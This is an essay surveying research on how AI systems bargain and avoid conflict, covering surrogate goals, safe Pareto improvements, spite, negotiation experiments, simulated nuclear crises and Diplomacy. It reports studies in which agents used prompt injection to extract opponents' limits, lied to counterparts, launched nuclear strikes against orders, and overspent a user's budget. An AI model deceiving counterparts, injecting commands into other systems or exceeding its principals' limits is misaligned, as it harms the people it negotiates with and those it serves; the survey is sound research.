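Oesterheld and colleagues tried to give surrogate goals to language models. They prepared 101 scenarios, each with an ordinary threat and a matching threat to burn money, and measured how often a model gave in to each. Simply telling a model about the surrogate goal worked poorly. Fine-tuning (training a model further on examples) worked much better, as did a method with three separate steps. In that method, the model checked for a threat to burn money, rewrote it as an ordinary threat, and responded to the new version without seeing the original.

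The three-step method also had the fewest side effects. When money might burn but nobody was making a threat, it changed the models' choices by at most about 1 to 5 percentage points, compared with about 9 for fine-tuning. The experiment used older models, such as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, and allowed them only to give in or refuse. It tested only the threatened side's behavior, so it provides little evidence about whether Alice would believe in the surrogate goal and switch to the harmless threat.

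### Playing the same game for lower stakes

Surrogate goals are a special case of the safe Pareto improvement, which Oesterheld and Vincent Conitzer introduced in 2022. The general method replaces a dangerous game with a less harmful one that the players have every reason to play in the same way.

Sauerberg and Oesterheld (2026), in *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements*, show how this could work in Chicken. Instead of driving, each player writes "dare" or "swerve" on a piece of paper. They have agreed beforehand what they will do for each pair of answers:

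| Answers | Payoffs in the original game | Payoffs under the agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Both dare | −9, −9 | −2, −2 |
| Only the first dares | 5, 1 | 5, 3 |
| Only the second dares | 1, 5 | 3, 5 |
| Both swerve | 3, 3 | 4, 4 |

Each new payoff is half the old one plus 2.5, so the players have the same reasons to dare or swerve as in the original game. If they play both games the same way, the agreement never leaves either worse off. They don't have to agree about who would have swerved, which is useful because each may expect to win.

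The extra value comes from an option the second player would never choose alone, which is to concede completely. This gives the first player 8 and the second 0. Their total of 8 is higher than the 6 they get between them when at most one dares, so they can agree to use this option and share the result. When only the first player dares, for example, the first receives 8 and pays the second 3. When both dare, they draw lots, with a 5 in 12 chance of a real crash and a 7 in 12 chance that both swerve. The average result is −2 each.

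If there is no such option, an outsider might help. Suppose every outcome except a crash gives the players 6 between them, and a crash gives them −18. They sell an outsider a ticket that pays 24 if both write "dare". If both do, they avoid the crash and collect 6 but pay out 24, which leaves them with −18, the same as if they had crashed. Their incentives haven't changed, but the outsider receives what the crash would have destroyed. If the outsider thinks each player has a 1 in 6 chance of daring, the ticket is worth 24/36, or about 0.67, and the players can share that price whatever happens.

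This assumes that the players can make payments of any size without loss and that the outsider can't influence the game. Two states would struggle to meet those conditions, because after a clash each would have to hand over about as much as it would have lost in a war. The players also have to agree on which safe Pareto improvement to use. Sauerberg and Oesterheld found that allowing payments in randomly generated games tended to make this choice harder, because there were more ways to divide the gains. But if the players can't agree, they are no worse off than in the original game.

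### Bargaining again after a clash

Clifton suggests that agents could make commitments with a fallback. If their demands clash, they try a second bargaining procedure, and if that fails, a third. *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games* (DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé, 2024) studies a version in which each side submits a program that can read the other's. The programs make their usual demands, but if those demands would lead to conflict and both programs allow renegotiation, they search for an outcome that is better for both sides.

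Each side is guaranteed only what it would get in its worst outcome that wastes nothing, which is 0.3 in the opening example. If both sides demanded 0.7, each would therefore get at least 0.3, the same as if it had given in completely, instead of 0.1. They may or may not manage to share the remaining 0.4 of the prize.

Making clashes less damaging could encourage greedier demands. If each side gets 0.3 from a clash instead of 0.1, A does better by demanding 0.7 rather than 0.5 once it thinks B is more than 50 percent likely to settle for 0.3, compared with 67 percent before. But B no longer has a reason to settle for 0.3, because demanding 0.5 now gives it at least as much whatever A does. If A realises this, it should demand 0.5 as well. In this example, the higher clash payoff helps if both sides think it through, but it could cause more clashes if they don't.

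DiGiovanni (2026), in *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, considers such methods unusually robust because they can make conflict less harmful without shifting bargaining power or requiring agreement about fairness. But he doesn't think AI systems are certain to use them, because the systems, or the people directing them, might first make commitments that rule out these methods. For example, an AI system that had bound itself never to reconsider a demand couldn't renegotiate after a clash.

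### Refusing some unfair offers

Clifton also mentions a proposal by the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky for agents with different standards of fairness. An agent can sometimes accept an offer it considers unfair, but not often enough for the other agent to gain by making it.

Suppose A thinks an even split is fair, but B wants to keep 0.6 and leave A 0.4. If A refuses, both get nothing. B would get 0.5 from a fair offer, so if A accepts the unfair one with probability r, B gains nothing by making it as long as

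0.6r < 0.5

A should therefore accept just under 83.3 percent of the time. If B sincerely believes that 0.6 is fair and won't ask for less, they still reach a deal about five times out of six, whereas they would never reach one if A refused every unfair offer.

The further apart their standards are, the more often A has to refuse. If B wanted only 0.51, A could accept about 98 percent of the time. If B wanted 0.7 and a refusal left each side with 0.1, as in the opening example, A would have to accept slightly less than two-thirds of the time, because above that rate B would gain by demanding 0.7.

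The rule discourages greed only if B knows about it before making a demand. A must also be able to commit to refusing at random, because once B has made the offer, A would rather have 0.4 than nothing. When the alternative to a deal is nuclear war, a 17 percent chance of refusing seems far too great a risk to take for a tenth of the prize.

### Valuing the other side's loss

These remedies rely on both sides wanting to avoid the losses from fighting. A spiteful actor values its rival's losses for their own sake, so it has less reason to settle.

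In the basic bargaining model, A wins a war with probability p, and fighting costs A and B the amounts a and b. Now suppose that each side also gains s for every unit the other loses. If A gets a share x in a settlement, then:

- A's value for the settlement = x − s(1 − x)
- A's value for fighting = (p − a) − s(1 − p − b)

A prefers the settlement when x > p − (a − sb)/(1 + s). The same steps for B give x < p + (b − sa)/(1 + s). Subtracting one limit from the other gives

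width of the bargaining range = (a + b) × (1 − s)/(1 + s)

At s = 0 this is the ordinary range, a + b. At s = 1 it is zero, because each side is as pleased by the other's loss as by an equal gain of its own, and no outcome can then be better for both. If only A is spiteful, the range shrinks to (a + b)/(1 + s), which never reaches zero. With costs of 0.1 each:

| Spite (s) | Range if both are spiteful | Range if only A is spiteful |
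|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 0.2 | 0.13 | 0.17 |
| 0.5 | 0.07 | 0.13 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.10 |

If only A is spiteful, a deal is still possible, but on worse terms for B. At s = 0.5 and even odds, the least A will accept rises from 0.40 to about 0.47. An actor could therefore gain by becoming spiteful, or by convincing others that it was, as with the desire for revenge that Omohundro described. If both sides did this, they could fail to reach a deal.

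Clifton also describes unforgiving agents, which would rather punish a rival forever than accept anything less than their preferred settlement. Two such agents with different preferences would behave as if they had made incompatible commitments, even though neither had chosen to commit. Clifton thinks such extreme cases are quite unlikely, but with even mild spite, smaller mistakes can lead to conflict when strength is hidden or demands might clash.

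### Where spite could come from

An AI system could become spiteful if its training rewarded it for doing better than others. Suppose developers train two systems against each other and reward each for its own score minus its opponent's. A point the opponent loses is then worth as much to a system as a point it gains, so the two have nothing to bargain over. If the reward instead compares each system with the average of nine others, a point lost by one rival is worth only a ninth as much. Two such systems would still have 80 percent of the bargaining range they would have without spite.

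Clifton notes that evolution can favour spite for similar reasons, and that an AI system could pick up human biases that make conflict more likely. But a system trained to win a game may not care about its opponent's losses outside that game. The worry is greater for systems that learn to compete for resources across many tasks.

There is some evidence that language models make spiteful choices. *neuralFOMO* (Ramamoorthy, Dhorajiya and colleagues, 2025) asked eight models to divide points between themselves and another model. In one version, a model could take 5 points and give its peer 7, or take 4 and give its peer 1. Anyone who cared only about their own points would choose the first option, while the second is better for anyone with s above 1/6. Another option gave the model −1 and its peer −6, which is the best choice only if s is above 0.75.

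Some models gave up points to reduce their peer's advantage, while others took as many as they could for themselves. But the points had no use, and the researchers told the models whether they were ahead or behind, which may have suggested that the aim was to win. The experiment also doesn't show whether competitive training caused the behaviour. To find out, researchers could train one copy of a model with absolute rewards and another with relative rewards, then offer both the same choices without mentioning winning.

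## How AI systems bargain in experiments

An AI system that bargained better than people would reach a deal more often when one was possible, and the deal would capture more of the gains available to both sides. It would also keep its agreements and not use its skill to exploit a weaker party. Most experiments measure only one or two of these things.

Finding more value for both sides is different from claiming a larger share. Suppose an employer and a job candidate would gain 60 points between them from a contract, and they split it equally. The candidate then mentions that working from another city would be worth 40 points to her, and this would cost the employer only 10. The change raises the total to 90, so with a lower salary each side could gain 45. If she had instead kept quiet about the city and pushed for 40 of the original 60, she would have gained more than 30 but less than 45,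 and the employer would have been left with 20.

People often miss such gains. In *PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026), 23 pairs of business students finishing a negotiation course bargained over a job contract with several terms. On average, the pairs achieved 87.4 percent of the largest possible joint gain. People did much worse in a less familiar game in *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (Qian, Zhu and colleagues, 2025). In groups of three, 216 people traded coloured chips, knowing only what the chips were worth to themselves, and received their gains in cash. In the medium-difficulty version, they achieved 59 percent of the best possible total. Scores for AI systems therefore mean little without human scores on the same task.

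### Contests between language models

In the largest contest so far, people from dozens of countries wrote instructions for AI agents, which then bargained with each other over a used chair, a rental contract and a job. All the agents ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model. *Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro et al., 2025) analysed more than 180,000 of these negotiations. Agents with warm, friendly instructions reached more deals. Dominant agents earned more from the deals they reached but created less value with their partners. They also tended to have longer conversations, which more often ended without a deal.

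The best all-round agent was instructed to write out its goals, its limits and the other side's likely priorities before negotiating. It reached agreement in 81 percent of its negotiations, one of the highest rates in the contest, and ranked in the 99th percentile for value created and the 93rd for value claimed.

The agent that claimed the most value used *prompt injection*, hiding commands in its messages for the other side's model to obey. It got its opponents to reveal their bargaining positions, then pressed them for terms close to their limits. They rated the experience among the worst in the contest. Between rivals who are hiding their strength, prompt injection could give one side the whole surplus. It could also make both sides afraid to let their systems talk to each other at all.

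GPT-4o-mini is now an old model, and each negotiation was a single encounter, so an agent had no reputation to protect. Jared Curhan, one of the researchers, says in Walsh's *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations* that warmth may matter less when power is very uneven, because a side with no alternative will put up with rudeness. The finding is therefore more relevant to rivals of similar strength.

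### Newer models against people

Zhu and colleagues had newer models negotiate their students' job contract, each against a copy of itself. They also tested the models with extra prompts that made them track the other side's preferences and plan each round.

| Negotiators | Share of the possible joint gain | With the planning aid |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 96.0% | 97.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 92.4% | 94.1% |
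| Business students | 87.4% | not tested |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 80.0% | 90.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 75.4% | 86.0% |

GPT-5 clearly did better than the students, wasting about 4 percent of the possible gain compared with their almost 13 percent. Without the planning aid, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash did clearly worse than the students, but no model did clearly worse with it. GPT-5.2 scored slightly lower than the older GPT-5, so a newer model isn't necessarily a better negotiator.

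Two copies of one model may find it unusually easy to guess each other's preferences. The researchers also narrowed 326 candidate models to 13 by screening out those that accepted deals when they should have walked away or that couldn't complete a negotiation.

GPT-5 also bargained directly with students. When they negotiated only the price of a property, GPT-5 took 60.3 percent of the gain on average. When they negotiated a job contract with several terms to trade, GPT-5 used the planning aid, and the students had just been coached in that kind of negotiation. GPT-5 took 46.2 percent of the gain in that exercise, which was statistically indistinguishable from half. About 92 percent of the sessions in each exercise ended in a deal. In direct play, GPT-5's clearest advantage over people was in claiming a larger share of a fixed sum, which does not make a settlement more valuable.

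Zhu and colleagues report that some models lied often when negotiating with other models. Gemini 3 Pro had a lie rate of about 40 percent, compared with 34 percent for GPT-5.2 and 11 percent for Grok 4. Models often lied more when they negotiated only over a price, probably because the other side could check less of what it was told, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate rose from 23 to 50 percent. Agents that lied more than their opponents got slightly larger shares, so training a system only to win good terms might also train it to lie. Other AI models made most of the judgements about what counted as a lie, though the researchers checked them against human judgements.

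In the chip-trading game, GPT-4o captured 62 percent of the possible gain, about the same as people did. People proposed trades that looked fair but were often rejected, while the models made cautious offers that conceded a lot and that other models usually accepted. An agent that Qian and colleagues had programmed to calculate the best offer from its beliefs about the other players did better than both, capturing up to 80 percent.

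No group mixed people with models, so we can't tell from the experiment how such an accommodating negotiator would do against a tough one. GPT-4o dates from 2024, but Qian and colleagues tried two later models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and OpenAI's o4-mini, and neither could reliably propose valid trades.

### Failed deals and bad deals

Language models lose potential gains by bargaining too slowly when time matters. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) tested them on supply-chain deals in which each side had private information and every additional round reduced the deal's value. In the baseline cases, the models reached agreement 96.8 percent of the time and found 91 percent of the possible gains before losses from delay. But they took an average of 2.75 rounds and kept only 65.4 percent after those losses. Programmed agents that updated their beliefs by the rules of probability always reached agreement,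 took an average of 1.25 rounds and kept 96.4 percent.

A 3.2 percent failure rate is tolerable for a company that can find another supplier, but it would be terrible if each failed negotiation meant war. At that rate, two rivals who had to renegotiate every year would have about a 48 percent chance of at least one breakdown in 20 years, assuming each year's talks were independent. Slow bargaining would also be dangerous if one side was losing ground during the talks.

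Models can also agree when they shouldn't. *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (2026) mentions a 2024 study by Davidson and colleagues in which models often accepted offers when they could have had better ones. One likely cause was poor arithmetic. In PieArena, GPT-4.1 correctly calculated the value of its deals only 5.4 percent of the time, while GPT-5.2 always did. Every model in PieArena avoided deals worse than walking away at least 95 percent of the time, and most almost always did.

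Newer models therefore seem to have largely overcome this weakness when the value of a deal is fixed and known, but not when the outcome is uncertain, as it would be in a deal over future resources. *Evaluating Rational Contracting in Natural Language* (2026) had models negotiate contracts between customers and suppliers in environments with different amounts of randomness. With no randomness, the contracts were fairly efficient. In one highly random environment, only 3 of 9 pairings of models produced contracts that benefited both sides. Of the accepted deals, 15.1 percent left an agent worse off than having no contract. A fairly simple program that made step-by-step concessions did better than the models.

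Better procedures may help as much as better models. *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?* (2026) reports that agents got better results from structured protocols than from free conversation. One way to add structure is to separate binding offers from ordinary messages, so nobody can mistake a remark for a promise. Human negotiators do something similar when they exchange drafts of a treaty.

### Agents that trade for people

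When an AI agent bargains for a principal, it has to find out what the principal wants as well as get good terms. Microsoft's *Magentic Marketplace* (2025) is a simulated market for studying this, in which AI agents for customers and businesses search, negotiate and pay. Because the customers and businesses are invented, researchers can easily repeat an experiment with a different model or a new form of manipulation, but no real person bears the consequences of the purchases.

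Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) had AI agents bargain over people's real possessions. In December 2025, Claude interviewed 69 Anthropic employees about what they wanted to buy and sell, and each employee received a $100 budget. Their agents then bargained without human involvement. They made 186 deals worth just over $4,000, including one for a snowboard identical to one the buyer already owned, and the employees exchanged the goods.

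Anthropic ran four versions of the market at once but carried out the deals from only one. In two versions, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, the company's most capable model at the time. In the other two, each person had an even chance of getting the much smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 instead. People with Opus completed about two more deals each than people with Haiku. For the same item, an Opus seller got $2.68 more on average and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less, in a market where the average price was about $20. One broken bicycle sold for $38 when the seller's agent was Haiku and $65 when it was Opus.

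People represented by Haiku, the weaker model, barely noticed the disadvantage. On a scale where 4 meant fair to both sides, they rated their deals 4.06 on average, while people with Opus rated theirs 4.05. Of the 28 people who had Haiku in one mixed market and Opus in the other, 11 preferred what Haiku got them.

A weaker state could likewise accept a poor settlement from a better negotiator and think it fair, so asking whether the terms felt reasonable wouldn't protect it. It might do better to copy Anthropic's design and simulate the same negotiation with several models, to see how much its own model was giving away.

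Instructions made little difference in this market. Employees who told their agents to bargain hard didn't sell more items or pay less for what they bought. They didn't sell at higher prices either, once Anthropic accounted for their higher asking prices. Instructions mattered a lot in the contest that Vaccaro and colleagues ran, but everyone there used the same model, so instructions were the main thing that could differ. Competitors had also refined their instructions in practice rounds, while the employees gave a few preferences in an interview of under ten minutes.

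The employees were volunteers trading with colleagues, and the sums were small. *The Art of the Automated Negotiation*, from Stanford's institute for human-centred AI, describes a smaller gap in simulated shopping, where buyers with weaker agents tended to pay about 2 percent more. It also describes an agent whose user had $500 to spend on an iPhone. The agent negotiated the price down from about $1,000 to $900 and bought the phone. A state could prevent this kind of overcommitment by letting its AI negotiator propose terms but not accept them, though it would lose some of the speed that makes AI negotiators attractive.

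### Simulated crises

The results look much worse when the alternative to agreement is war. In 2024, Rivera and colleagues had language models run invented countries that could negotiate, trade, launch cyberattacks or use nuclear weapons. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) reports that every model escalated at first, and that most models occasionally took violent or nuclear action, though peaceful actions were more common. A 2025 study of 12 later models had similar results. Better reasoning didn't reduce the danger, and some models disobeyed orders by launching nuclear strikes.

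In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) gave models a more detailed crisis. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of two nuclear-armed powers in 21 games. On each turn, both sides announced what they intended to do, then secretly chose what they would really do from 30 options, which ranged from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war and included eight kinds of concession.

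In more than 300 turns of simulated crises between Claude, Gemini and GPT-5.2, no model chose any of the eight options for making concessions. Their mildest choice was to return to the starting position, which they did 6.9 percent of the time. Claude used tactical nuclear weapons in 86 percent of its games, Gemini in 79 percent and GPT-5.2 in 64 percent. Threats led to counter-escalation more often than to compliance.

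Deadlines seem to have made GPT-5.2 much more aggressive. It used tactical nuclear weapons 17 percent of the time in games with no stated end and every time in games with a deadline. Against other models, it lost every match with no stated end and won 75 percent of those with a deadline. A losing side with a few turns left is in much the same position as a declining power in Powell's model. Payne can't fully separate the effect of the deadlines from that of the scenarios that contained them.

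The models' actions didn't reliably match what they announced. Claude's actions matched its signals 84 percent of the time when little was at stake, but once a crisis reached nuclear levels it usually acted more aggressively than it had signaled. Accidents made the mismatch worse, because the game sometimes replaced a chosen action with a more extreme one and told only the side whose action had changed. Two of the three all-out nuclear attacks were accidents of this kind, in which the game escalated an already drastic action by GPT-5.2. Gemini chose the third deliberately.

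The design probably encouraged some of this behavior. Every match ended with a winner, decided by knockout or by the final balance, so a concession moved a model closer to losing and no compromise counted as a success. The setting drew on the Cold War, and one of the two countries had a leader described as tolerant of risk. A model that took risks as this leader was following the description it had been given. This is not very reassuring, because a government would also give its system a description of its role, and a missile launched by a system following that description would do just as much damage.

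*The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) asked eight models for advice on single decisions instead of having them try to win a game. It used 151 scenarios written by experts in international relations, varied the countries and the wording, and collected about 380,000 answers. In the crisis scenarios, the share of answers that recommended threatening or using nuclear weapons ranged from 8 percent for Baidu's ERNIE 4.5 to 23 percent for GLM-4.7, both Chinese models. Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended no escalation most often, in 58 percent of its answers, but it also recommended using nuclear weapons most often, in 1.9 percent.

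Models don't always escalate, and their advice depends heavily on how someone asks. When Jensen and colleagues asked the same crisis question five times, a model gave the same answer every time in only 43 percent of cases. Seven of the eight models recommended nuclear options most often when advising North Korea, even though the scenario was otherwise identical. *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?* (Touchent, 2026) found that some models recommended a nuclear strike far less often when they reasoned in Japanese instead of English. A rival would struggle to predict such a model's advice, or to learn much about it from a few tests.

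Few of these studies include people. One exception is a 2024 comparison by Lamparth and colleagues, which put language models and national security experts through the same simulated crisis between the United States and China. Payne writes that the models were more aggressive than the experts and barely responded to differences between opponents. Later studies give no reason to think newer models behave differently, but nobody seems to have repeated the comparison with a model from 2026.

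### Diplomacy

In the board game *Diplomacy*, players represent European powers, negotiate alliances and then reveal their moves at the same time, and nothing forces them to keep their promises. Cicero, which Meta built in 2022, reached human-level play by combining language with strategic planning. Payne notes that AI research on the game has found impressive negotiating skill and a worrying tendency to deceive.

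Cicero was built only to play Diplomacy, but ordinary language models can now play it too. *Democratizing Diplomacy* (2025) tested each model as France against the same set of opponents. Larger models scored higher on average. OpenAI's o3 outscored Moonshot AI's Kimi-K2 by 3.1 points when nobody could negotiate, but by only 0.65 points when players could, a gap small enough to be due to chance. Alliances may have held o3 back and helped Kimi-K2, the weaker planner, keep up, but 20 games per model are too few to confirm this.

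The board game Diplomacy is a poor test of whether AI systems can find deals that benefit everyone, because one player's gain is always another's loss. Since players need allies only until they can manage without them, the game is a better model of the period before someone gains a decisive strategic advantage than of a lasting settlement. *Measuring Fine-Grained Negotiation Tactics of Humans and LLMs in Diplomacy* (2025) cites earlier work in which changing the prompt was enough to make a cooperative model adversarial, so a model's record in the game may not tell us much about how it would behave with different instructions.

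### Repeated games

Chupilkin (2026), in *Multi-Agent Strategic Games with LLMs*, tested a game close to Salib and Goldstein's, with the outcomes ranked in the same order. In each round, agents either attacked or did nothing, and the game ended at the first attack or after ten rounds. Copies of the same model played each other. Chupilkin ran 80 games under each of four conditions, spread across GPT-5, GPT-5 Mini, Claude Sonnet and Gemini.

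| Condition | Games that ended in an attack |
|---|---|
| Two agents, unknown number of rounds | 65% |
| Three agents, unknown number of rounds | 81.3% |
| Two agents who know there are ten rounds | 100% |
| Two agents who can send messages | 42.5% |

Copies of the same model don't always cooperate. They may agree easily on a job contract but still attack each other to avoid being attacked first.

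If both sides know that round ten is the last, neither can lose future cooperation by attacking then, so both should attack. If both expect this, they also have nothing to lose by attacking in round nine, and the same logic applies to every earlier round. The models mostly followed this reasoning, though they stayed at peace for an average of 1.7 rounds first. For AI-backed actors, the equivalent of a last round could be the moment when one side expects to gain a decisive advantage.

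The other two results are harder to interpret. Some of the increase with three agents comes from having one more agent who might attack. If each agent attacked independently at the rate implied by the two-agent games, about 79 percent of the three-agent games would end in an attack. But the agents weren't really independent, since about half the attacks in the basic game came from both sides at once, so the third agent may still have made the others more fearful.

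Allowing messages seems to have reduced attacks. Nearly all the attacks came in the first round, before either agent had seen a message from the other. The reduction must therefore have come mostly from telling the agents that they could exchange messages, or from how the prompt described this, rather than from what they wrote. We can't call the attacks mistakes, because Chupilkin ranked the outcomes without giving them values, so an agent couldn't work out how much future peace was worth.

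Different companies' models have behaved differently in repeated games. In a tournament that Payne ran with Baptiste Alloui-Cros in 2025, models made nearly 32,000 decisions about whether to cooperate. Google's models exploited cooperative opponents, while OpenAI's kept cooperating even when this badly hurt their results. Anthropic's model was the most flexible. These differences would matter to a state choosing an AI negotiator and to its rivals.

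More capable models won't necessarily cooperate more. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* (2026) describes a 2026 benchmark in which models that reasoned better were quicker to betray the other side in games played only once. That is what a good reasoner should do if it cares only about its own score. The benchmark also tested repeated play, reputation, outside mediators and binding contracts as ways of sustaining cooperation. A contest between AI-backed actors for nearly all future resources might happen only once, which would make repeated play and reputation much less useful.

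### AI as a mediator

An AI system could also mediate between people rather than bargain for one side. Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine (2024) takes the written opinions of people who disagree about a public question, drafts a statement that the whole group might accept, and revises it in response to their criticism. In trials, participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators somewhat more often than not, and groups were less divided afterwards.

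This mediator finds acceptable wording, which is a large part of many negotiations. But the participants weren't dividing anything, had no secret weapons, and could ignore the result without harm.

### Games in which agents read each other's strategies

In theory, agents that can inspect each other's strategies can agree to cooperate only with those who will do the same. Early programs were bad at this. In a 2013 tournament, each program could read its opponent's code before deciding whether to cooperate. *The Open-Strategy Dictator Game* reports that analysing the code was so unreliable that the top finishers ignored it. The next tournament let programs simulate their opponents instead.

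Language models can both write and read programs, which makes the idea easier to test. In *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games*, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) had models submit programs that received each other's code before choosing a move. The models wrote programs that analysed the opponent's strategy and adapted to it. This is an advance on the earlier tournaments, but a program that can analyse its opponent can also identify one that cooperates unconditionally and exploit it.

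The rules of these games also guarantee that the program a player shows is the one that makes the move, which rival states couldn't assume.
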